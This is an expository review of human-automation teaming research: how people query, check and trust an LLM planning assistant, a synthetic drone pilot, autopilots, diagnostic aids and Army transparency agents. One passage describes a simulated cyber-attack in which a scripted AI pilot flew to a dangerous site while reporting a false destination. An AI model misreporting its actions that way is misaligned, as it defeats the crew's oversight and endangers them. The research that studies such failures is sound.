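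Schneier (2026) drew attention to the study in *AI for Military Support*, on his security blog, and one reader reasonably asked whether the participants had been more careful because they knew that researchers were watching. The paper cites reports that Israeli operators in Gaza approved suggestions from Lavender, a system that identifies suspected combatants, in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence that commanders had agreed to accept. If so, rapid approvals would be stronger evidence of the commanders' rules than of each operator's trust in the system.

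### A planning assistant that received few questions

None of these participants could ask the aid anything. *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant that people could question, and counted their questions. The assistant used a large language model, which is software that is trained on text and can answer questions in ordinary language. Ten employees of the simulation company CAE, none with military experience, protected a simulated industrial site from intruders and other threats. They could send out a drone, a patrol boat, a security guard, an armed unit and an emergency vehicle.

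Whenever the situation changed, the assistant displayed a suggested next step, such as sending a guard to help a lost civilian. Participants could ignore the suggestion, ask for more detail or type their own questions. Each person did four sessions, two with the assistant and two without. The low-demand sessions had five threats, one after another over ten minutes, and the high-demand sessions had fourteen, some at the same time.

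Price and colleagues used the chat logs to count simple interactions, which were yes or no answers to an offer from the assistant, and specific questions that participants thought of themselves. Participants averaged 3.8 simple interactions and 1.0 specific question per session under low demand, and 4.0 and 0.7 under high demand. They consulted the assistant little in both conditions, and neither difference was statistically significant. Relative to the number of threats, however, they consulted the assistant less under high demand, with about one specific question for every twenty threats, compared with about one for every five under low demand.

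Price and colleagues counted queries but could not tell which were redundant, because they did not record what a participant already knew before asking or whether the answer was worth the time. They had also invited participants to use the assistant however they wished, to help find its limitations, so some questions were probably tests of the assistant. The small number of questions does not prove under-trust, because most threats called for much the same response and participants may have learned all they needed from the first suggestion.

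Rated trust did fall under high demand, from 70.0 to 52.5, as did ratings of the assistant's reliability, from 79.5 to 62.0. The researchers judged most of the assistant's suggestions credible but did not measure its accuracy, so the lower ratings may or may not have been deserved.

Participants asked the assistant very few questions, but they spent about a fifth of their time looking at it and about a quarter less time watching the simulation. Under high demand, they investigated 67% of threats with the assistant and 84% without it, although they resolved about the same proportion. A system that constantly volunteers advice can evidently distract people even when they ask it almost nothing. The assistant's long text messages and unpolished display probably made the distraction worse.

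Some of the answers were also wrong. When a participant asked whether more armed units were available, the assistant replied that they were, although the scenario had only one. The assistant ran on OpenAI models from 2024, and a newer model might make fewer such mistakes. With this one, a participant would have had to check the answer against the list of available units, so it would have been better to consult the list first.

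## A software pilot that waited to be asked

The planning assistant that Price and colleagues tested always displayed its advice on the screen, and people asked it very little. By contrast, researchers at Arizona State University and the Cognitive Engineering Research Institute studied a software teammate that seldom offered information its teammates would need next. It flew a simulated drone as part of a crew with two people, and it could answer messages and request the information it needed.

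Teamwork researchers use "pushing" to mean giving a teammate information unasked, and "pulling" to mean asking a teammate for it. Observers in these experiments counted both in the crews' text messages, so the evidence on queries is more direct than in the supply or target-detection cases. But like Price and colleagues, they did not record what each sender already knew, so readers can still only infer whether a query was redundant.

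### One photograph, message by message

Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016), in *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, describe a crew of three who sit at separate consoles and communicate only by text chat. The navigator plans the route, the pilot controls heading, altitude and airspeed, and the photographer operates the camera. They have 40 minutes to photograph as many targets as they can.

While the aircraft flies to its next target, say H-area, the navigator should send the pilot the target's name, any limits on airspeed and altitude, and the effective radius, which is how close the aircraft must come for a photograph to count. The photographer then tells the pilot what the camera requires, such as an altitude above 3,000 feet, and the two settle on an altitude and speed before the aircraft arrives. Once the aircraft is within the radius, the photographer takes the picture, compares it with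 examples of good ones and tells both teammates whether it is acceptable. The pilot can then leave for the next target.

The photographer's last message is an outcome report. Without it, the pilot may stay for no reason, or leave too early and have to come back. "I am at 2500 feet now" is a progress report from the pilot, and "Roger that" is only an acknowledgement.

The timing of these messages matters as much as their number. Cooke and colleagues measure it with a ratio, in which I is the time when the navigator's information arrives, N the time of the negotiation over altitude and speed, and F the time of the photographer's feedback:

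coordination score = (F − I) / (F − N)

If the information arrives at minute 0, the negotiation takes place at minute 3 and the feedback comes at minute 4, the score is 4. If the navigator instead sends the information at minute 3.5, the score is 0.5. A score below 1 means the pilot and photographer negotiated before they had the navigator's limits.

Late messages also produce queries that look foolish afterwards. One of the researchers' examples of poor communication is a pilot who asks for the next target just as the navigator sends it. The pilot could not have known the answer was coming. In an earlier experiment with all-human crews, recipients took 10.5 seconds on average to open a chat message, so messages could easily have crossed.

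Cooke and colleagues class it as good communication when a photographer asks whether the aircraft is at 2,000 feet before taking a picture. In at least the later versions of the task, the photographer's own screen showed the altitude, so a glance at it would have been a quicker, independent check. The question may have been redundant unless the pilot was about to change altitude.

### Ten teams with each kind of pilot

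The Air Force Research Laboratory built the software pilot with ACT-R, a framework for simulating human memory, attention and skill. The pilot had about 2,400 rules and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. The project ended in March 2016, years before today's large language models, and the pilot could handle only limited English. The researchers gave its teammates sample messages to copy and advised them to avoid abbreviations and not to assume that the pilot was a native speaker. It probably could not have interpreted a typing error such as "haere" for "H-area".

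Ten of the thirty teams flew with the software pilot, and ten flew with a novice pilot, who was a participant like the other two team members. The last ten had an expert pilot, an experimenter who followed a script for requesting and passing on information at the right moments. Each team flew five missions. The first four had 11 to 13 targets and the fifth had 20 (Demir, McNeese and Cooke, 2019, *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations*).

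The table gives averages from Cooke and colleagues. The message counts appear to be per mission and to cover the whole team, including the pilot.

| | Software pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status updates | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |
| Inquiries, first mission | 5.5 | 14.2 | 17.9 |
| Inquiries, fifth mission | 5.8 | 7.4 | 12.7 |
| Repeated requests | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Team score (maximum 1,000) | 293 | 249 | 398 |
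| Target efficiency (maximum 1,000) | 820 | 866 | 939 |

Cooke and colleagues report photographs through two scores rather than as a simple count. The team score falls when a team misses targets, photographs them slowly or spends time with warnings or alarms showing. Teams with the software pilot scored about the same as those with a novice, with no statistically significant difference, and teams with an expert scored higher than both.

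Target efficiency starts at 1,000 for each target and loses one point for every second spent within the target's radius and 200 points for a bad or missed photograph. The software pilot's teams scored significantly lower than the novices' teams. The 46-point gap is equivalent to 46 extra seconds at every target, or about one more failed photograph for every four or five targets. McNeese, Demir and colleagues (2018) found the same ranking in *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate*.

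Only the teams with an expert improved their team score over the missions. The novices' teams showed no significant change, and the software pilot's teams scored lower in the fifth mission than in the first. The extra targets in the fifth mission may explain some of the drop.

These results probably overstate how well the software performed. In four missions it stopped interacting with its teammates, even when they wrote to it clearly and in good time. The researchers treated the scores for those missions as missing and estimated them statistically. This makes sense for studying how people work with a functioning software pilot, but a real crew would have had to deal with the failures. It also sets aside the missions that most resembled the blank booking form, and Cooke and colleagues do not describe what the two people did when the pilot went silent.

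### More questions or fewer messages

Cooke and colleagues conclude that teams with the software pilot pulled information more than they pushed it. Demir and colleagues repeat this but also write that the all-human teams pulled and pushed more than those teams did. The published averages fit the second statement much better than the first.

In the first mission, teams with the software pilot made fewer than half as many inquiries as teams with a novice. They still made fewer in the fifth, but the gap was small by then. They also sent more than twice as many status updates as inquiries. Suggestions and plans also count as pushing information, so including them would widen that difference. On these figures, the software pilot's teams communicated less and did not over-query.

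In the novices' teams, inquiries fell by almost half between the first and fifth missions. In an earlier all-human experiment, status updates rose over the missions while inquiries tended to fall, as one would expect if people learned what their teammates needed and sent it before anyone asked. Inquiries in the software pilot's teams hardly changed, but they were already so low that it is hard to say whether these teams failed to learn or had few inquiries to eliminate.

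Repeated requests are the best sign of trouble. They were rare in all teams, at less than one per mission, but the software pilot's teams made the most, even though they made fewer inquiries overall. If the average of the first and fifth missions is representative of all five, these teams made about one repeated request for every 8 inquiries, compared with one for every 23 in the novices' teams and one for every 37 in the experts' teams.

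Even these repeats were not necessarily redundant. If a pilot hasn't understood a message, sending it again in plainer words may be the only way to get an answer. The category also mixes questions with commands, because the observers counted any request for the same information or action.

Another analysis of the chat also points to less communication. Demir and colleagues divided each mission into one-minute windows and noted which crew members sent a message in each. They calculated determinism, roughly the extent to which patterns of activity recur in sequences instead of in isolation. A perfectly repeating record scores 100%. In three example missions, determinism was 52% with the software pilot, 34% with a novice and 47% with an expert.

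Demir and colleagues describe the software pilot's teams as rigid, but in their example the high figure tended to come from stretches when nobody wrote anything, because silence counts as perfect repetition. *Team Coordination and Effectiveness in Human Autonomy Teaming* (2019) associates the best performance with a moderate level of stability, as in the experts' teams, which at least suggests that a crew can be too predictable as well as too erratic.

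### Why the people volunteered less

Demir and colleagues attribute the lack of volunteered information to entrainment, meaning that one member's way of communicating spreads to the others over time. The software pilot could request what it needed for its own task but had little information about its teammates' tasks, so it rarely anticipated what they would want. Its teammates supposedly adapted by waiting to be asked too.

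This is plausible, but the counts for the whole team do not establish it. The novices' teams sent 19.3 status updates per mission, or about 6.4 per member if all three contributed equally. The software pilot's teams sent 4.4 fewer. A pilot that sent almost none could account for the whole difference, even if its two human teammates volunteered as many updates as members of the novices' teams did. Counts for each crew member would settle the question.

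If people did volunteer less information, the effort of writing may also have discouraged them. A navigator had to put a target's name, type, limits and radius into full sentences in a single message, because the pilot might misunderstand anything shorter. A remark that would take two seconds to type to a colleague could easily seem not worth writing out in full for the pilot.

People may also write less to a teammate just because they think it is a machine. An earlier experiment separated the effect of this belief from the effect of the software's actual limitations. Each of the 20 teams had a human participant as its pilot, but in ten teams the researchers told the other two members that the pilot was a synthetic agent. This is a version of the "Wizard of Oz" method, in which a person secretly plays the part of a machine.

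Cooke and Myers (2013) reported in *Issues Relevant for Synthetic Teammate*, from preliminary observations, that crews ignored the supposed agent and wrote to it tersely. The final message counts do not support this. Teams that believed they were working with an agent exchanged about 109 messages per mission and the others about 102, a difference that was not significant. The researchers counted each message regardless of length, so the teams that believed in the agent may still have written shorter ones.

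Those teams also made 696 suggestions, against 511 in the other teams, and nearly all came from the navigator and photographer. The difference was not significant, though Cooke and colleagues take it as a sign that people wanted more control over a machine. Either way, that many suggestions is hard to reconcile with ignoring the pilot. Navigators and photographers who believed their pilot was software rated it a better team member than the others rated their human pilot, and were more willing to work with it again.

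These navigators and photographers may not have firmly believed that the pilot was synthetic. Afterwards, 90% of them answered yes when asked whether they had at any time suspected that the pilot was human. This was a leading question, so some may have realized the pilot was human only when they read it. The experiment still gives little reason to think that the label "synthetic" makes people stop communicating.

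A later training experiment gives better support for entrainment. In 30 teams, an experimenter posed as an AI pilot. Before the missions, some teams received coordination training based on the idea that timely exchanges introduced by one member can have lasting effects on the rest. These teams later anticipated one another's needs more, photographed targets faster and overcame more of the pilot's malfunctions. The improvement lasted even though the pilot never volunteered information during the missions, so people evidently do not have to copy a teammate that waits to be asked.

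### Queries when displays and pilots failed

A crew that plans well can manage with few questions in routine flight. The Arizona researchers also tested what happens when something breaks. Demir and colleagues describe an experiment in which 20 teams flew ten missions over two sessions, one or two weeks apart. An experimenter again played the pilot, this time imitating the real software's limited vocabulary.

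Automation failures removed information from a display. For example, the photographer's screen might stop showing the aircraft's status. The photographer could then ask the pilot for it, and this query was useful because the status was no longer on the screen.

Autonomy failures were malfunctions of the supposed software. In one kind, the pilot left a target before the photographer had finished, and somebody had to notice and send it back. In another, it kept adjusting the altitude for the wrong target until a teammate repeated the correct information.

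A third kind made the pilot keep asking a question that a teammate had already answered. The navigator could break the loop by sending the details of the next target. These repeated questions are the clearest redundant queries in this research, and the pilot was scripted to ask them.

Researchers sorted 22 teams that flew such missions into high, medium and low performers, and calculated how many times a minute each group asked for or volunteered information. The high-performing teams made 0.81 requests a minute in normal flight, 1.22 during automation failures and 1.63 during autonomy failures. They asked more even though they were also volunteering more, with volunteered messages rising from 1.18 a minute to 1.59 and then 2.04 across the same conditions.

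But frequent requests alone did not distinguish a good team. During automation failures, the weakest teams asked for information 1.35 times a minute and the medium teams 1.04 times. The weakest teams barely raised their rate during the other kind of failure, when the pilot was malfunctioning, making 1.39 requests a minute. Total messages did not differ significantly between the groups.

These results do not show that the requests caused the recoveries. The researchers sorted the teams by how many failures each overcame, and a capable team might both ask more and recover more. The counts also included the pilot's own messages, so a pilot stuck on one question would have raised the rate of requests by itself. Still, many of the human queries sought to replace information that the experimenters had deliberately removed, so at least those were not redundant.

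With practice, the teams overcame more of the automation failures but fewer of the autonomy failures. Demir and colleagues compare two teams in the final mission. One overcame every failure, and all its members wrote more during each one. In the other, the navigator sent nothing while the pilot malfunctioned, and the team did not recover.

That mission also included a simulated cyber-attack, in which the pilot flew to a site known to be dangerous while reporting a different destination. Most teams handled this badly. Asking the pilot again would only have produced another false report. The crew needed an independent check, such as comparing the aircraft's position with the navigator's map.

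### Trust in a pilot that never volunteered anything

If people trust teammates who anticipate their needs, a silent software pilot might lose their trust even when it flies well. In *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate* (2021), Bhatti, Demir and colleagues looked for a link between trust and anticipatory pushing, which means sending a teammate information in the expectation that it will be needed. They counted instances of pushing in data from the 30 teams in the training experiment. Participants filled in a trust questionnaire after a first mission without failures and again after four missions with failures.

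In the missions with failures, navigators and photographers volunteered more information to each other, and navigators also volunteered more to the pilot. The largest flow was from navigator to pilot, probably because the pilot needed the navigator's information for every target. Trust in the supposed AI fell even as navigators sent it more information, so frequent messages were not a sign of confidence. The extra information was apparently a response to the AI's malfunctions, and perhaps an attempt to control it.

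The paper reports these findings inconsistently. According to its abstract, people volunteered less information to the AI under failures, but according to its results section they volunteered more. The discussion describes rising trust between the human teammates, but the results include a fall in navigators' trust in photographers. The missions with failures also always came after the routine one, so teammates might have communicated more and trusted each other more because they had already worked together for hours.

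In *Exploring the Relationship between Anticipatory Pushing of Information and Teammate Trust*, a master's thesis based on the same experiment, Bhatti (2021) found that volunteered information was associated with trust between the human teammates in the missions with failures. Bhatti and colleagues found no such association for trust in the AI, and they acknowledge that trust might lead people to volunteer information as easily as volunteering information might lead to trust. They also define trust partly as the expectation that teammates will share needed information, so the two are partly connected by definition.

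The experimenter who played the pilot answered questions according to a script and never volunteered information, in good conditions or bad, so the study could not test whether people would trust a software pilot more if it kept them informed. It also did not separate the effect of that silence from the effect of the malfunctions. One group of teams had received training that emphasised the pilot's shortcomings, and their trust in it held up better over the missions, but they performed no better than teams with the control training.

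## Silent autopilots and too few checks

Army units in the Gulf War reordered supplies when they heard nothing about their first orders, but people can also take silence to mean that all is well. Pilots have good reason to do this, because an autopilot is usually working properly when it is silent, but they may not look for a problem until it is hard to correct.

Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, blamed poor feedback rather than too much automation. He traced it to automatic equipment that was intelligent enough to take over people's work, but not intelligent enough to handle every abnormal situation or keep people informed as a human colleague would. He thought either more or less intelligent equipment would be an improvement.

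### The autopilot and the fuel leak

One of Norman's examples comes from a captain's February 1987 report to a voluntary reporting system run by NASA. The aircraft had three engines and a crew of three. Shortly after it levelled off at 35,000 feet, the second officer was feeding all the engines from the number 2 fuel tank. He saw that the level in the number 3 tank was falling too, although no engine should have been drawing from it. He didn't know why, but he told the captain, who sent him to the cabin to look at the wing through a window.

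While the second officer was gone, the captain noticed that the control wheel was turned to the right. He had the first officer, who was flying, switch off the autopilot, and the aircraft tended to roll. One wing had become lighter than the other, and the autopilot had been turning the wheel to keep the aircraft level. The second officer came back and said that a large amount of fuel was streaming from the wing. By then, the aircraft was about 2,000 pounds out of balance.

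The autopilot had worked properly throughout, which is why nobody noticed the imbalance sooner. Norman thinks that if the captain had instead handed control to a first officer flying by hand, the first officer would probably have said something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more", and the crew would have looked for a cause much earlier. Such a progress report is useful even if the speaker doesn't know what is wrong.

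Norman also writes that the outer right engine of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power in 1985 while the autopilot compensated. Nobody noticed in time, and when the autopilot reached its limit, the aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it.

The comparison with a human co-pilot is a thought experiment. Norman planned a formal test, but at the time he could describe only an informal replay of the fuel leak in a NASA simulator. The second officer in the replay missed the position of the control wheel, even though he had read the original accident report. The moving wheel was technically feedback, since any of the crew could have seen it, but it was too subtle to be much use.

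Human colleagues can also be silent, as Norman's third case shows. In 1979, as a commuter aircraft approached an airport on Cape Cod, the first officer told the captain that they were too low. The captain did not answer, because he was incapacitated and may already have died of a heart attack. The aircraft crashed. The captain died, and the first officer and six passengers were seriously injured. The captain was also president of the airline and had just hired the first officer. He hardly ever acknowledged such calls, although the airline's rules required it, so his silence gave the first officer little reason for alarm.

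When people can count on getting an acknowledgement, its absence is a warning. Some invented numbers show how much the habit of answering matters. Suppose that one captain in 1,000 becomes incapacitated during an approach, and that a healthy captain answers each call with the same probability, whether or not he answered the others. If healthy captains answer 95% of calls, three unanswered calls in a row raise the chance of incapacity from 0.1% to about 89%. If they answer only 10%, the chance rises to just 0.14%.

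The first officer could have checked independently, because the descent was too steep and the airspeed too high. But crews can be slow to act on such signs. In a simulator study by United Airlines, captains pretended to be subtly incapacitated during an approach, and a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground. The other crew members took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to recognise and correct the problem.

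Norman also explains why designers leave feedback out. Their task seems complete once the equipment controls what it is supposed to control, and it can do that without telling anyone what it is doing. He thought any competent programmer could write a warning for a fuel leak or for unusual compensation by the autopilot, but the next problem would involve a different system and a slightly different fault. Adding an alarm for each possibility would not solve this, because crews already had so many alarms that they found them as irritating as informative. He wanted feedback more like ordinary cockpit conversation, which informs people continually without nagging, but he acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to build it.

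Norman's cases suggest that too little checking can be dangerous. He did not count how often crews checked their instruments, so the cases don't show how common the problem is.

### Opening the readings behind a diagnosis

Complacency is closely related to automation bias, which means relying on a computer's advice instead of thoroughly examining the available information when making a decision. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, studied both by counting checks.

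In their first experiment, 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. The system controlled oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity by itself until a part such as a valve or sensor broke. An alarm then came on, and the student had to identify the fault and order the right repair. Three-quarters of the students had an automated aid that displayed a diagnosis with the alarm. Some versions of the aid also recommended actions, and the most automated version carried them out once the student agreed.

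The students could check a diagnosis against the raw readings, but each reading stayed hidden until they clicked on it and then appeared for only ten seconds. The computer logged every click. The researchers had worked out in advance which checks would settle each diagnosis. The simplest faults required two readings, moderately complex ones required three or four, and the most complex required two readings and two test adjustments to the system. Most studies of checking lack such a standard for telling necessary checks from unnecessary ones.

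During training, the researchers warned the students that the aid was not perfect and told them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. The students made 93.5% of the necessary checks on average, and this rate stayed steady over two hours of work with the aid. Over the same period, they opened fewer readings that were useful but not necessary. Those extra readings are close to redundant queries, so the students became more efficient without becoming noticeably more careless.

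The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got the next one wrong. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 (43%) accepted the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 students who worked without one, 13 identified the same fault correctly.

Only 7 of the 18 students who made these errors had skipped a necessary check. The other 11 had opened everything they needed to see that the aid was wrong. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right. Those who missed it spent their usual time on each, which suggests that they looked at the readings without taking them in.

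Manzey and colleagues tested this in a second experiment with 88 students, all of whom used the most automated aid. As soon as a student accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the readings had shown. Eleven students had accepted it, and six of them had not made all the necessary checks. The other five had made them all, but four of them could not correctly recall what they had seen. Three of those four said the nitrogen flow had been normal, although it had been much too low. The fifth student remembered the contradictory readings but could not clearly explain why he had followed the aid anyway.

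These numbers are small, but they support Bainbridge's doubts about making operators keep a log.

The second experiment also tested whether an earlier failure makes people more careful. Half of the students encountered a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session as well as at the end. Only 2 of these 44 students accepted the final wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had seen no earlier failure. The number of correct diagnoses the aid had given before the final one, either 5 or 20, made no significant difference.

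Among students who worked through the longer session, those who saw the aid fail early opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, and those who saw no failure opened 92.0%. The second group therefore skipped about three times as many. The early failure also reduced students' rated trust in the aid. Their trust slowly recovered as the aid gave more correct diagnoses, but they kept checking almost everything.

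### Checking alarms and checking silence

The aid in these experiments at least signaled that something was wrong. Many warning systems send an alarm when they detect a problem and are otherwise silent, so users have to decide whether to check for problems when there is no alarm as well as when there is one.

Schuler and Yang counted both kinds of check in *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*. In their experiment, 41 university students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a target while an aid searched four photographs for human figures, all of which counted as threats. In each of 100 ten-second trials, the aid announced either "danger" or "safe". The students could look at the photographs themselves, but switching screens took half a second and hid the tracking task. The aid's "danger" announcements were right 70% of the time and its "safe" announcements 84%. The students had to work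 out its accuracy from feedback after each trial.

The students accepted "safe" messages without checking them 44% of the time in the first 25 trials and 65% of the time in the last 25. For "danger" messages, the rate rose from 29% to 54%. The number of students who accepted more than 90% of the "safe" messages unchecked rose from 8 to 20.

This may look like growing complacency, but the scoring rules suggest that many of the checks were not worth making. A correct answer about the photographs earned up to 5 points, while tracking earned up to 10 points per trial. A threat was present in 11 of the 70 trials with a "safe" message, so looking could gain at most

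11/70 × 5 ≈ 0.8 points

on average. After "danger", 9 of 30 messages were false, so looking could gain at most 1.5 points. If a look cost more than that in lost tracking points, the student was better off not looking.

The students' results fit this account. Their threat-detection scores barely changed, from 102 points in the first 25 trials to 99 in the last 25, while their tracking scores rose from 156 to 202. Practice probably explains some of the improvement in tracking. The conclusion also depends on the small penalty for missing a threat. If the penalty had been 50 points instead of 5, a check after a "safe" message could have gained a student nearly 8 points, and accepting most of these messages unchecked would probably have been a mistake.

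Schuler and Yang call the aid "silent" when it raised no alarm, but it gave the students a "safe" message. A crew with a silent autopilot gets no such message and might treat real silence differently.

*Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024), a dissertation, pools results from experiments in which people did two tasks at once. On average, people checked 59% of alarms and 35% of non-alarms, but these averages are shaky because they come from only three articles for alarms and two for non-alarms. When the automation was 10 percentage points more accurate, people checked alarms about 5 points less and non-alarms about 9 points less, although the difference between those two rates was not quite statistically significant.

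### Why people check too much or too little

The evidence is strongest for the effect of past failures, because Manzey and colleagues randomly assigned students to experience an early failure or not, then counted the readings they opened. A single failure made their checking more complete. Lost shipments may have affected supply units in a similar way, but this is an inference, since no one compared otherwise similar units with good and bad service.

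Manzey and colleagues also varied how much work a check took by including faults of different complexity. Students made 97.6% of the necessary checks for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the most complex. The drop for the most complex faults was largest among students with the most automated aid, who usually opened the readings but often omitted the test adjustments. Their aid made all the adjustments during repairs, so they may have fallen out of the habit of making any themselves.

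People do not always ignore alarms because checking them takes effort. Schuler describes four experiments that Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek published in 2014, in which participants ran a simulated chemical plant. When most alarms were false and participants had no way to check them, they ignored many. When they could check, they ignored far fewer, even when the researchers made checking more laborious. People who ignore an unreliable alarm may therefore lack a practical way to check it.

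When the researchers in the same series made the participants' other task more demanding, participants went back to ignoring alarms. A busy person loses more by turning away from other work, so a check that was worth making in a quiet period may no longer be. This is risky because emergencies often increase both the workload and the harm from a missed failure.

The effect of silence as the normal sign of success is only inferred, because none of these experiments compared the rate of checking in a group whose system reported its successes with the rate in a group whose system did not. Schuler and Yang's results for "safe" and "danger" cannot replace that comparison, because the two messages also differed in accuracy and in the consequences of a mistake.

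Past experience is a plausible reason why silence leads to too many checks in one place and too few in another. A pilot who has flown for years with a silent autopilot and had no trouble would expect failure to be unlikely, while a supply unit that has heard nothing about several parts that never came would expect it to be likely. Both estimates may be reasonable, but the pilot's is dangerous if the automation hides the early signs of a rare failure.

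### What aviation automation should report

*Automation*, a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's 2003 human factors design standard, calls automation "silent" when it gives poor feedback. It warns that such automation may surprise its users and lead to coordination failures.

Under the standard, an automated system should keep users informed of its operating mode, intent, function and output, and continually aware of whether it is working and what results it is producing. This means reporting both progress and outcomes. A system that runs for a long time without incident should give some sign that it is still monitoring, so that users can tell it hasn't stopped.

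The standard uses the stronger "shall" instead of "should" when it requires designers to make automation failures unambiguously obvious and to inform users of malfunctions, potential failures and declining performance.

These rules also discourage excessive reporting. Automation should not interrupt people during critical moments or periods of high workload, and false alarms should not be so frequent that users come to mistrust the system. Users should also monitor critical functions independently of its reports, but nobody should have to spend more than 20 minutes at a time only monitoring.

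The rule on automation failures would not have helped much with Norman's fuel leak, because the autopilot had not failed. A light confirming that it was still working would have stayed on while the imbalance grew. A more relevant rule requires designers to let users monitor automated systems, with displays of status and trends "as needed". A trend display could have shown the crew that the autopilot was turning the wheel further and further to the right, but a designer would have had to foresee that a crew might need one.

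## Army agents that explain their plans

The FAA's standard requires automation to keep users informed of its intent as well as its output. Researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory have studied what people need to know about an agent's intent. An agent here means software, sometimes inside a robot, that senses its surroundings and chooses actions to reach a goal. The Army agents displayed their plans without being asked, unlike the software pilot that seldom volunteered information.

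Most of the Army experiments tested explanations that people saw before deciding what to do, not reports of what happened afterwards. Participants usually accepted or rejected a suggestion and could not question the agent, so the researchers did not count queries. Any effect on over-querying therefore has to be inferred.

### What, why and what next

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) sorts the information an agent can display into three levels. Level 1 covers what the agent is doing, including its current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 covers its reasoning and the constraints it considered. Level 3 covers what it expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed and how uncertain the prediction is.

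The levels follow Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the parts of a situation, understands them and projects what will happen next, with each step building on the one before. An agent's display doesn't have to work that way, and Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its expected result.

Here is an invented message from a robot carrying supplies to a squad, written at each level, with an outcome report for comparison.

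| Content | Message |
|---|---|
| Level 1: what it is doing | "Taking the east road to the rally point." |
| Level 2: why | "Rubble is blocking the north road." |
| Level 3: what it expects | "Arrival in 14 minutes, with an 80% chance of being on time." |
| Outcome report | "Arrived at 10:20 with all supplies." |

The first three messages could all be accurate even if the robot later fell into a ditch. Level 1 includes the agent's current progress, so it overlaps with progress reports. But the model has no separate level for the result of a finished action.

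An accurate forecast can even give people more reason to ask about the outcome. If the office worker's booking program predicts an 80% chance of getting the room and then doesn't report the result, a two-minute query saves 0.20 × 60 = 12 minutes on average. With a forecast of 99%, the same query would save only 0.6 minutes on average, so it would be redundant.

Explaining a plan in advance may also help an operator interpret a later silence. Chen and colleagues describe a display that Kilgore and Voshell proposed for unmanned vehicles that lose contact with their operator. The display marks where contact was lost, where the vehicle was heading, where its program will send it while contact is lost, and where it will go once contact returns. An operator with this display would have less reason to keep querying a vehicle that cannot respond, though she still wouldn't know whether it had arrived.

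Chen and colleagues did not expect more transparency to always raise trust, since people should trust an agent less when they learn it is unreliable. They wanted people to accept more of an agent's correct suggestions and reject more of its wrong ones. They also distinguished reliance from compliance. Operators rely on an agent more when they consult fewer other sources, and they comply when they follow its suggestions. An operator who reads three intelligence reports and then adopts the agent's plan has low reliance and high compliance. The experiments mostly measured compliance, so they provide little evidence of how much people checked for themselves.

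### Reasons for changing a convoy's route

RoboLeader is an agent that recommends routes for a convoy. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017), Wright, Chen and colleagues had 60 participants use it to guide three vehicles through a simulated town. The participants also watched camera feeds for threats and answered questions from their commander. In each of three half-hour missions, RoboLeader suggested six route changes, two of which were wrong. Participants could identify the wrong ones without its help, because icons on a map marked possible dangers and command sent messages confirming the dangers or reporting that they had cleared.

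Each participant saw one of three kinds of message, which differed only in how much of the agent's reasoning they revealed. Twenty people received only a recommendation to change the route. Another 20 also received the reason, such as a possible roadside bomb. The remaining 20 were told how many hours ago RoboLeader had received the information, as well as the reason and the recommendation. None of the messages predicted what would happen on the new route.

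| Message | Wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | Wrong suggestions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 3.25 | 46% |
| Recommendation and reason | 1.14 | 81% |
| Recommendation, reason and age of information | 2.65 | 56% |

The reason alone helped a great deal, but adding the age of the information removed most of the benefit. Of the eight people who accepted every wrong suggestion, six had received no reasons. The groups did not differ significantly in how many correct suggestions they rejected, so the reasons did not simply make people more inclined to refuse. The groups also did not differ significantly in rated workload or in overall decision times at the wrong suggestions.

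Participants could find all the information in the reasons elsewhere on the screen, but the reasons probably made the recommendations easier to check. If RoboLeader recommended a detour because of fog, and command had just reported that the fog was gone, a participant could see the conflict without first working out which danger had prompted the recommendation.

People who received only the recommendation and reason made the best decisions but gave RoboLeader the lowest trust ratings. This fits Chen and colleagues' warning against treating higher trust as the goal.

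Wright and colleagues think participants deferred to the agent because the age of the information was ambiguous. Someone who learns that a bomb report is four hours old still has to guess whether the bomb is there. Wright and colleagues also suggest that participants had too much information, but this is less convincing because the addition was only a few characters long and rated workload did not rise. The experiment is better evidence against adding a detail that people can't interpret than against long explanations.

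In a second experiment, the map also marked dangers on the alternative route. RoboLeader's reasons then had little effect on how often people accepted wrong suggestions, though also showing how old the information was again appeared to make decisions worse. Explanations may help less when users can already see the facts behind a choice. A review, *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), reports that people whose questionnaire answers suggested a low tendency to complacency did better than others when RoboLeader gave reasons.

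### Accepting or rejecting a plan for unmanned vehicles

Two other experiments used a simplified version of IMPACT, a system for planning the movements of air, ground and sea vehicles that defend a base. College students chose between two plans, one of which the agent marked as its preference.

Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017), in *Humans and Autonomy*, describe the earlier experiment by Mercado and colleagues, which had 24 scenarios, eight with each of three displays. One display gave only the basic plan, another added the agent's reasoning, and the fullest also added forecasts and their uncertainty. Alerts during the scenarios supported the agent's preferred plan 63% of the time and the alternative 37%, so a student who always followed the agent would have been right 63% of the time.

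When the display showed the agent's reasoning, students accepted fewer wrong recommendations and rejected fewer correct ones. They made the best decisions and reported the most trust when the display showed the most information. The added information did not slow their responses or raise their rated workload.

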